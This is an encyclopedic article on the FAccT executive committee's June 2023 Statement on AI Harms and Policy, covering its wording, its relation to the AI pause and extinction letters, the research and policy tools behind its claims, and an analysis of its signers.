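# The FAccT Conference's 2023 Statement on AI Harms and Policy

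## The statement, its wording and the open letters before it

The "Statement on AI Harms and Policy" is a one-paragraph public statement that the executive committee of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published in June 2023. Its signers ask policymakers to make full use of existing research and tools to address the harms of AI systems. More than 250 people have signed it alongside the committee's five members: Carlos Castillo, Alexandra Chouldechova, Maria De-Arteaga, Michael Ekstrand and Seth Lazar. Writers sometimes cite it as Castillo et al. (2023), but the five names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who wrote the text. The statement came out about two weeks after a far better-known sentence on the risk of human extinction from AI, and people usually read it as a reply.

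FAccT published the statement on an undated page. The best evidence for when it appeared is VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, a news report written while the conference was meeting in Chicago from 12 to 15 June 2023. The statement was therefore public by 15 June at the latest, and the reporter called it new, but the exact day is uncertain. VentureBeat counted "over 150" signers and FAccT's page now lists "250+", so roughly a hundred people probably signed after the first publicity.

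### FAccT and the field around it

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, sponsors the conference. FAccT first met in New York in 2018 as FAT* and took its present name in 2020. It covers the social effects of computing systems, and its contributors come from computer science, statistics, law, philosophy and the social sciences. A typical programme might include a new method for making predictions fairer alongside an audit of a system in use or a legal paper on discrimination. The 2023 call for papers, with deadlines in January and February of that year, already listed the regulation of "large/foundation models" (general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT) among its legal topics. The organisers also acknowledged in the call that most of the work so far had come from North America and Europe.

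CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, reported that 828 people from 35 countries attended the Chicago meeting. The conference has kept growing since. The program chairs reported a record 985 full-paper submissions for the 2026 meeting in Montréal, up from 812 the year before (FAccT, 2026).

The executive committee is responsible for carrying out the conference's strategic plan. A separate steering committee votes on changes to the by-laws, which FAccT (2023) publishes. The June 2023 statement therefore has the backing of five office-holders and the individuals who signed it, and carries much less authority than a resolution of the ACM or of everyone who attended.

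Outsiders often describe this community as "AI ethics" and contrast it with "AI safety". Both names are loose. "AI ethics" usually refers to researchers who study present harms, meaning damage that AI systems in use have demonstrably caused, such as biased or wrongful decisions. "AI safety" refers to researchers who work on severe risks from more capable systems, up to existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). The two groups overlap, and the labels are misleading because some of the best-known writers on extinction are moral philosophers, and a faulty algorithm that causes a patient to lose treatment is a safety problem in the ordinary sense.

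### The letters of spring 2023

Two documents on the dangers of AI had already drawn wide attention that spring. The earlier one, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March and soon became known as the pause letter. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

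The pause letter combines worries about propaganda and lost jobs with the question of whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its proposed remedies include new regulators, liability for harm, watermarking and a system of auditing and certification. The first footnote, which supports the claim that AI poses profound risks, cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper from FAccT's own 2021 proceedings on the hazards of ever larger language models. The next item in the footnote is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a standard work on existential risk from AI.

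Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the FAccT paper, did not welcome the citation. They published a formal response through DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* dates the response to 31 March. According to the summary introducing DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of "so-called AI" come from the acts of the people and corporations deploying it, and regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

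The four did agree with parts of the pause letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a passage in which they endorsed several of its recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful parts. In another passage, which Axbom (2023) reposted the same day, they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. This is an early and blunt form of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces the attention, money or regulation devoted to present harms. Mitchell also had a more practical objection. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than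 GPT4".

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The whole text is one sentence of 22 words. The signers say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and they put that risk alongside two other "societal-scale risks", nuclear war and pandemics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists.

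CAIS gave two purposes for the sentence. Experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, so a short text might open up discussion. It would also create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that each would know the others did. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said in an article carried by the NZ Herald that the organisers kept the statement short because a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message" and because they wanted to unite people who disagreed about specific risks and remedies. CAIS also acknowledged present harms. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff called it crucial to address the negative impacts that people around the world already feel, and Hendrycks listed misinformation among the immediate risks.

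### The paragraph, sentence by sentence

The FAccT statement has five sentences and about 130 words. In the first, the signers "welcome the growing calls" to develop and deploy AI in a way "that protects public interests and fundamental rights". They do not say which calls they mean. The pause letter might be one of them, since it includes demands for regulation, audits and liability. The extinction statement fits less easily, because it concerns survival and does not mention rights. Either way, the opening is friendly and contains no rebuke.

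The second sentence names harms ranging from "inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny life-saving healthcare" to language models that make manipulation and misinformation worse. The signers say their research "has long anticipated" harmful impacts from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability".

The pause letter concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4, and CAIS wrote of "advanced AI". The FAccT signers' phrase "all levels" sets no such threshold, since a crude scoring formula in a hospital can do serious damage, and so can a large language model. One could stretch the phrase to cover future systems far beyond those of 2023, and a signer worried about extinction may well have read it that way. Although the wording allows both readings, the examples suggest the narrower one, since both concern kinds of systems already in use, and "has long anticipated" refers to research already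 done.

In the third sentence, the signers write that their research offers ways to "design, audit, or resist AI systems" in defence of human rights, democracy and social justice. Developers design a system, and either they or outsiders can audit it. An audit in this field is a structured check of a system's behaviour and effects against stated criteria. "Resist" implies that the right response to some systems is to refuse them or fight their use. The extinction statement has no counterpart to this, and the nearest thing in the pause letter is the moratorium, which would stop laboratories from training new models but leave existing ones running. The FAccT signers do not specify who should resist, or which systems.

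The fourth sentence calls in general terms for "sound policy" based on years of research. The request itself is in the fifth, where the signers say they "already have tools to help build a safer technological future" and "call on policymakers to fully deploy them".

This final sentence exists in two versions. On the sign-on form that FAccT circulated, the signers have tools "to build" a safer future; on the published page, they have tools "to help build" one. The form's wording is stronger because it implies that the signers need no other tools. VentureBeat quoted the version with "help" during the week of the conference, so the milder wording was not a later retreat. However, anyone who signed through the form signed the stronger version.

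The statement does not contain the words "extinction" or "distraction", and it does not name CAIS or any company. The signers cite no study, name no law and do not list the tools they want policymakers to deploy. They also never rank one risk above another. This matters for later arguments based on the statement, because someone can believe that present harms deserve action and still consider extinction more important, less important or a fantasy.

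The committee had been more specific in November 2022, when it joined the chairs of the upcoming conference in a FAccT statement on technology and human rights. That statement named Iran and Tigray and described internet shutdowns, drone attacks on civilians, and facial recognition used against women who protested against the mandatory hijab. Only the committee and the chairs signed it. A text meant for hundreds of signatures has to be vaguer, and the committee may have reasoned as Hendrycks did, though no member seems to have said so.

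### Whether it is a reply to the extinction statement

The case for calling the FAccT statement a reply is mainly circumstantial. It came about two weeks after the extinction statement, and VentureBeat contrasted its focus on current harms with "the previous petitions". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), co-written by a member of the committee, had criticised the extinction statement on the day it appeared.

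Each piece of this evidence has some weight, but less than it seems to. The conference calendar partly explains the timing. The June dates and the paper deadlines were set before either letter existed, and a committee that wanted its colleagues' signatures had an obvious moment to ask, with hundreds of them in one building. The contrast in VentureBeat was the reporter's own, and it covered the pause letter as well as the extinction statement. Lazar's essay is good evidence of what Lazar thought, but four other people also issued the FAccT statement, and its text does not include the essay's arguments about urgency.

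If the paragraph is a reply to another document, the pause letter is a better candidate than the extinction statement. The pause letter called for new regulatory authorities and a six-month pause in which to write new safety protocols. "We already have tools" answers that demand directly. It is a much weaker reply to the extinction statement, which contains no proposals.

The reaction of one prominent signer also counts against reading the statement as a rebuttal. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, shared it on Twitter. VentureBeat reported that she then quoted an Institute for Advanced Study working group's view that present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both warrant urgent attention. A person could consistently sign both statements, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh of the University of Edinburgh did.

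Readers may have carried the word "distract" over from the DAIR reply of ten weeks earlier, which did contain it. Gebru signed both that reply and the FAccT statement, but her three co-authors on the reply are not on FAccT's list of signatories.

An account by the drafters would settle the matter, but none of the five appears to have published one. The closest thing is *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 article in which two of the signers, Lazar and Nelson (2023), called the prevailing technical agenda of AI safety inadequate to the critical questions. They noted that large AI companies were putting money into that agenda while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Because the article gives only two signers' views a month later, it cannot establish what the committee meant in June.

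The FAccT statement is probably best described as a contribution to the public argument about AI, which both letters had expanded. Sarah Fox, a general co-chair of the conference and a signer, described the occasion similarly in ACM's press release (2023), referring to "growing public discussion" about the social challenges of AI. The statement can reasonably be called a reply in that broad sense, but the more than 250 people who signed it did not sign a rejection of concern about extinction.

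### Later statements by the committee

The committee has not issued another statement on AI policy in general since the 2023 statement. In July 2026, the menu of the FAccT website listed the 2023 statement among the pages for that year's conference. Elsewhere, the menu listed two statements by the executive committee, the 2022 statement on human rights and one on AI warfare.

The warfare statement led to a dispute that may explain some of the conference's silence since. According to the FAccT executive committee's report on the dispute, community members asked the committee in April 2024 to speak about Gaza. The committee released the statement on AI warfare on 24 May, withdrew it four days later with an apology, and added a call for an end to the Israeli invasion. The ACM then told the committee that ACM conferences were not to make such statements. In July the ACM's chief executive, Vicki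 Hanson, said the ACM would not approve the 2025 conference until the text on Israel and Gaza came down, and the committee removed it.

The committee could find no ACM policy from before April 2024 on public statements, and the policy was not clearly extended to individual conferences until an amendment that June. Committee members complained that it was too vague for them to tell what they could say in future. The June 2023 statement predates all this and is still on the site. It is unclear whether the ACM would let a FAccT committee publish a similar statement today.

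## The evidence and policy tools the statement relies on

The signers of the FAccT statement claimed that research had long anticipated the harms of AI systems and that tools against those harms already existed. The studies discussed here are evidence for or against those claims, not the signers' own sources. The first claim holds up well, but the second is harder to defend. The tools exist, and a few have worked impressively, but governments that wrote them into law have seen few results so far.

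### Healthcare algorithms

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

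The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year, on the assumption that patients with higher costs are sicker. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score). But cost is a poor measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated about $1,801 less in annual costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and worse treatment when they sought it. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

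To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation on the hospital's records. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a predictor can only estimate in advance, so it is not the result of a repaired algorithm. The researchers also trained new models. The top group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions, which is a more realistic guide to what a better target can achieve. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, and a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the measured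 bias by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues were still working with the company to bring such a fix into use, so the study showed that a remedy was available but did not show that patients had benefited from it.

"Our research" seems a fair enough description, although none of the four signed the FAccT statement. Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan presented early results at the conference's 2019 meeting. Julia Stoyanovich, who signed the statement, and Wood assigned the paper to their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

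The phrase "deny life-saving healthcare" fits less well, because the patients all had insurance and the programme offered extra help on top of ordinary treatment. Missing out on it could harm a very sick person, but the hospital did not refuse anyone an operation or a drug because of a score.

An older and much simpler formula is a better match. It is the standard equation laboratories use to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and it used to include an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of similar White patients. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* gives this as a case where an algorithm could restrict access to kidney transplants. The US transplant network banned the race-based version in 2022 and then told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. The Associated Press reported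 in 2024 that more than 14,000 of them had gained an average of two years.

Outright refusals of care come mostly from insurers. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleging that it used a prediction tool called nH Predict to cut off nursing care after hospital stays. The estates put the tool's error rate at over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But by their own account only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the rate is weak evidence about denials in general. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed, without deciding whether the tool had wrongly denied anyone care.

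Lawmakers have moved faster than the courts. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, rather than an algorithm alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Arizona passed a similar law, effective July 2026. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began a six-state trial in which contractors use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Only a human clinician may refuse a request, but the contractors earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse.

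### Language models, misinformation and manipulation

The signers' other example was language models that worsen "manipulation and misinformation". In the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had warned that people with no interest in the truth could use large models to produce plausible text in bulk, for instance to fill extremist message boards. At FAccT 2022, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, presented *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which lists 21 risks. They separated risks already observed from those only expected, and put cheaper and more effective disinformation in the second group. They also warned that users might trust a humanlike conversational system too much, which would make them easier to manipulate.

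Large experiments have since tested whether these systems can change minds. In the biggest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

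In a second study, published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot about real candidates before the 2024 presidential election. A bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of television advertisements in earlier elections.

These results bear out the forecasts about what the models could do. They are weaker evidence of damage to public life, because the participants had agreed to a political conversation, while a propagandist has to get people's attention first. "Long anticipated" also slightly exaggerates the case for language models, since the FAccT papers appeared only one and two years before the statement. Others saw the problem too. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, partly for fear that people would use it to write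 misleading news. But the signers were right on the substance, and the statement doesn't claim that they were first.

### Audits, model cards and the Blueprint

Algorithmic audits, model cards and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights are most likely the tools the signers had in mind. All three were well known in the field by 2023.

An auditor picks a system and a standard, gets some form of access, runs the system on suitable data and compares the results across groups of people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades*, from the conference's first meeting in 2018, is the classic example. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin tone, and ran them through three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while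 no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated that audit for a 2019 paper, all three companies had improved, and Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. No law forced the companies to act. Bad publicity from the first audit seems to have been enough, at least for a fault that engineers could fix with better data.

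A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format at the conference in 2019. The developer states what the model is for and which uses are out of scope, describes the training and test data, and reports performance separately for relevant groups, such as older women or speakers of a dialect. A buyer can then see if a system with 95% accuracy overall does badly on the people it will be used on. But developers write the cards themselves and can leave out whatever they like. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 and found that developers usually filled in the section on training, and were least likely to complete those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

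The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint in October 2022, and some of the people who worked on it later signed the FAccT statement. It has five principles:

- safe and effective systems
- protection against algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice and explanation, so that people know when a system is in use and why it reached its result
- human alternatives, consideration and fallback, so that people can opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix problems

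The Blueprint was nonbinding guidance. It also did not specify how to test for most of these things, so an agency that wanted to "fully deploy" it would have had to write its own tests.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, a few weeks after the FAccT statement, comes closest to a direct test of the signers' advice. Employers in the city who use certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

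The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still fully comply with it, although other discrimination laws apply.

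In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a keen job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper's title refers to the fact that when an audit is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is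 breaking the law or is not covered by it.

Better evidence on enforcement came in December 2025, when the state comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place. Misrouted complaints are a serious failure because, according to Wright and colleagues, the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively.

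Enforcement may now improve. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement by the agency in general, backed by more money and staff. The city has also been slow to act on its own use of AI. In September 2026, the comptroller found that it had only partially carried out his 2023 recommendations on government use of AI, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

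Hardly anyone deployed the tool, so a defender of the FAccT statement could fairly reply that New York never tried the full deployment the signers asked for. That reply is less convincing for the audits that employers did publish.

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the published audits, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Clients have an incentive to do this because the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit. Stricter enforcement would make some of these audits public.

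It would not fix problems within the audits themselves. Gerchick, Danaé Metaxa (who signed the FAccT statement) and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose that in the example above another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and only two advanced. The women's true selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 0.35, and their impact ratio would be 0.7 instead of 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors report how many people in each group score above the median, which reveals little about outcomes when an employer interviews only the top 5%. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

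The healthcare study shows a deeper problem with the impact ratio, which is that it can miss bias. Black patients were 11.9% of Obermeyer's sample and 17.7% of those the software selected automatically, so the software selected them at a higher rate than White patients. A New York-style audit would have found nothing wrong for Black patients and would have given White patients an impact ratio of about 0.63. Detecting the bias required comparing the scores with how ill people actually were. The same check in hiring would require data on how well candidates do the job, which an employer never has for the people it turns away.

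Both explanations for New York's weak results are therefore true. There are so few audits because enforcement is poor and the definition is loose, and the existing audits reveal little because of the choice of statistic and the missing data. More enforcement alone would mostly produce more audits that reveal little. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, which would have been more useful before the first law.

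### The federal order and the EU's high-risk rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to guidance requiring US federal agencies to assess AI systems that affected people's rights or safety, and test them for discrimination where relevant, or stop using them. The deadline was December 2024, with extensions possible. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when the requirements had been in force for about seven weeks, too short a time to judge whether they worked. His administration's replacement guidance, from April 2025, kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses and gave agencies another year to comply.

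The European Union has the most ambitious rules, but it has postponed them. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring and for pricing health insurance. The rules for such uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed them until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time. In her view, the real problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which the amendment did not change.

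One official reason for the delay, that technical standards were not ready, counts against the statement's claim about tools. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following these standards. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them in May 2023, a month before the FAccT statement. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

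## Who signed, and who also signed the extinction statement

Five committee members issued the FAccT statement, and 279 other people, most of them academics, have signed it. At least ten also signed the extinction statement, and two signers, David Krueger and Alan Chan, helped create it. In 2023, several others publicly called talk of extinction a distraction.

### The committee and the open list

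Castillo, De-Arteaga and Ekstrand are computer scientists, Chouldechova is a statistician and Lazar is a philosopher. Stone (2022), in *Seth Lazar elected to the FAccT Executive Committee*, announced in October 2022 that Lazar would serve for three years, so he had been on the committee for about eight months when the statement came out.

FAccT lists the committee members separately from the other signers, who appear under the heading "Signing Community Members (250+)". That list has 281 entries, but two people appear twice. "Community" is a loose term here, since people signed through an open web form, and the page still has a link inviting people to sign. Sixteen entries have no affiliation. Three signers gave only one name, and one gave an email address instead of an employer.

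According to its press release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) verified its signers by email or personal contact. FAccT's page does not mention any checks, but this matters little for the total, since removing every entry without an affiliation would still leave 263 of the 279 signers. Nobody had to attend the conference or publish there to sign, so dividing 279 by the 828 people at the Chicago meeting would not measure the community's level of support.

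Roughly 200 of the 279 signers listed a university or an academic research institute as their affiliation. Nine are from the University of Michigan and eight are from Carnegie Mellon. The academics include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who are known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI; Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley; and the legal scholar Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago. A few signers are from Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya and Mexico, but North American and European institutions dominate, as they do in the conference's research.

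About 30 signers came from advocacy groups, think tanks and other nonprofits. Seven work at Data & Society, a New York research institute, and others at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Timnit Gebru signed as founder of DAIR, and Joy Buolamwini signed for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Both worked on the *Gender Shades* audit, so the phrase "our research" literally applies to them.

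Another 20 or so worked at companies. Six were at Google or Google DeepMind, including the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Microsoft Research and Salesforce had two each, and one signer gave his employer as "a technology company". Nobody listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. According to FAccT's page, affiliations are for identification only, so the Google employees did not commit Google to the statement's positions, such as the idea that people should "resist" some AI systems. Four more signers described themselves as artists or illustrators. Many artists were protesting in 2023 about image generators trained on their work, which may be why these four signed, although the statement does not mention copyright.

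The list gives only academic posts for the two best-known former officials, Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton) and Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University), so they are easy to miss. VentureBeat opened its report with their White House careers. Nelson had led the office that published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Venkatasubramanian had advised the White House on it.

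### Ten names on both lists

The extinction statement had a different group of signers. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed when it came out. Many more joined later. The Center for AI Safety sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes physicists, a US congressman, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. Dozens of OpenAI and Anthropic employees signed, but Brauner and Chan (2023) write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay in Time, that most signers were academics who did not work for industry. Roose's headline therefore suggests a larger industry role than the list shows.

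At least ten people signed both statements. Their employers match on the two lists, so these are very unlikely to be different people with the same names.

| Signer of both statements | Affiliation in 2023 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Christian | UC Berkeley and University of Oxford | Author of *The Alignment Problem*, a book on both biased algorithms and AI safety |
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon University and University of Oxford | Game theory and AI ethics |
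| Andrew Critch | Encultured AI and UC Berkeley | AI safety |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | AI safety |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | University of Edinburgh and Alan Turing Institute | Philosophy of AI |
| Zachary Kenton | Google DeepMind | AI safety |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | AI safety |
| Nicolas Moës | The Future Society | European AI policy |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | AI governance and global risks |
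| Roman Yampolskiy | University of Louisville | AI safety |

Eleven people signed both statements, counting Alan Chan, whose signature on the extinction statement is self-reported. He and Jan Brauner, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, wrote in the Time essay that they had signed it. The eleven are about 4% of the individuals on FAccT's list. Both lists stayed open, so the true overlap may be somewhat larger.

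That 4% does not measure how many FAccT signers worried about extinction, partly because the two organisations recruited differently. CAIS wanted experts and public figures and had volunteers collecting signatures, while FAccT circulated a form among people connected with the conference. A doctoral student or an illustrator on FAccT's list may never have had an invitation from CAIS. Others may have taken extinction seriously but not wanted to sign alongside AI executives, or objected to the comparison with nuclear war.

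Some FAccT signers who are not among the eleven have obvious ties to work on extreme risks. Haydn Belfield gave his affiliation as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Wyatt Tessari L'Allié signed for AI Governance and Safety Canada. We can't infer from these signers or the eleven how common such concern was in the wider field, because all of them chose to sign.

The overlap is also lopsided. At least half of the ten are AI safety researchers who signed a statement from the AI ethics side. Far fewer people from the ethics side signed the extinction statement. None of the five committee members is among the ten, and neither are Gebru, Buolamwini, Raji or Narayanan. So the overlap is better evidence that people worried about extinction could accept FAccT's text than that FAccT's leading figures could accept CAIS's.

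Some of the ten are hard to assign to either side. Kasirzadeh and Kenton helped write the taxonomy of language-model risks that Weidinger and colleagues presented at FAccT in 2022, as did Gabriel and Abeba Birhane, who also signed the FAccT statement. Chan and Krueger co-wrote a paper, presented at the 2023 meeting, on the harms of increasingly autonomous AI systems. These people may have signed the FAccT statement simply because their own conference asked them to.

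### The double signers' reasons

Krueger has said the most about the extinction statement. He told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that he had "initiated" it (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). For most of his career, he said, human extinction from AI had been taboo, and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. In 2023 he similarly told O'Brien of the Associated Press that people used to mock him for his concerns. He added that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and saw many ways for things to go badly, of which extinction was historically the most controversial.

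That explains how someone could start the extinction statement and sign FAccT's at least two weeks later. If the extinction statement was meant to make one neglected subject respectable, its supporters did not have to drop other subjects.

Chan's role was smaller but substantial. Brauner and Chan said they were volunteers who had helped create the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They denied that it distracted from present harms, arguing that those harms and extinction risk have common causes. One of their examples was the kind of healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied.

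By contrast, Critch argued in June 2023 that harms to individuals and groups also count as "societal-scale" once they are widespread enough. The CAIS statement had used the same term for the class of risks that includes extinction, pandemics and nuclear war. Under Critch's definition, that class could also include harm from a biased algorithm that affects millions of patients.

None of the eleven seems to have explained publicly why they signed the FAccT statement. The most natural explanation is that they agreed with it. They may also, or instead, have wanted an easy way to answer critics who accused people warning about extinction of ignoring present harms. We can't tell which from a list of names. Chan, at least, seems to have agreed with the statement, since he went on to argue at some length in the Time essay for independent audits and public oversight of AI.

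People who signed both statements could also give one kind of risk more weight than the other. Krueger (2026) stated his ranking in the title of his essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. He wrote it two and a half years after the FAccT statement, and his views may have hardened by then, but he told the Canadian committee that he had been worried about extinction since about 2012.

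He also told that committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no current technique is adequate for controlling a system much smarter than people. If he held a similar view in 2023, he must have read "We already have tools" in the FAccT statement as being about the harms of existing systems, or as promising only partial help, rather than as claiming that existing tools were enough for every risk from AI. The same is probably true of Yampolskiy, who has long argued that people may be unable to control advanced AI.

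### Signers who objected to talk of extinction

Other signers objected to the focus on existential risk. Raji said in June 2023 that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from tractable problems they could start on straight away. In October, Buolamwini objected to minimising existing harms by calling hypothetical existential ones more important, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The same month, Lauren Goodlad, a literary scholar at Rutgers University, warned against letting "narrowly defined and far-fetched risks" divert attention from actual harms.

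These three versions of the distraction argument differ in strength. Raji's remark was about what people work on. Buolamwini made a more specific claim about money and legislation, and aimed it at people who rank future harms above present ones. Krueger later ranked them that way, but the extinction statement does not. Buolamwini's and Goodlad's remarks came about four months after the FAccT statement, so they show what two signers thought in October but cannot fill in what the June text left out.

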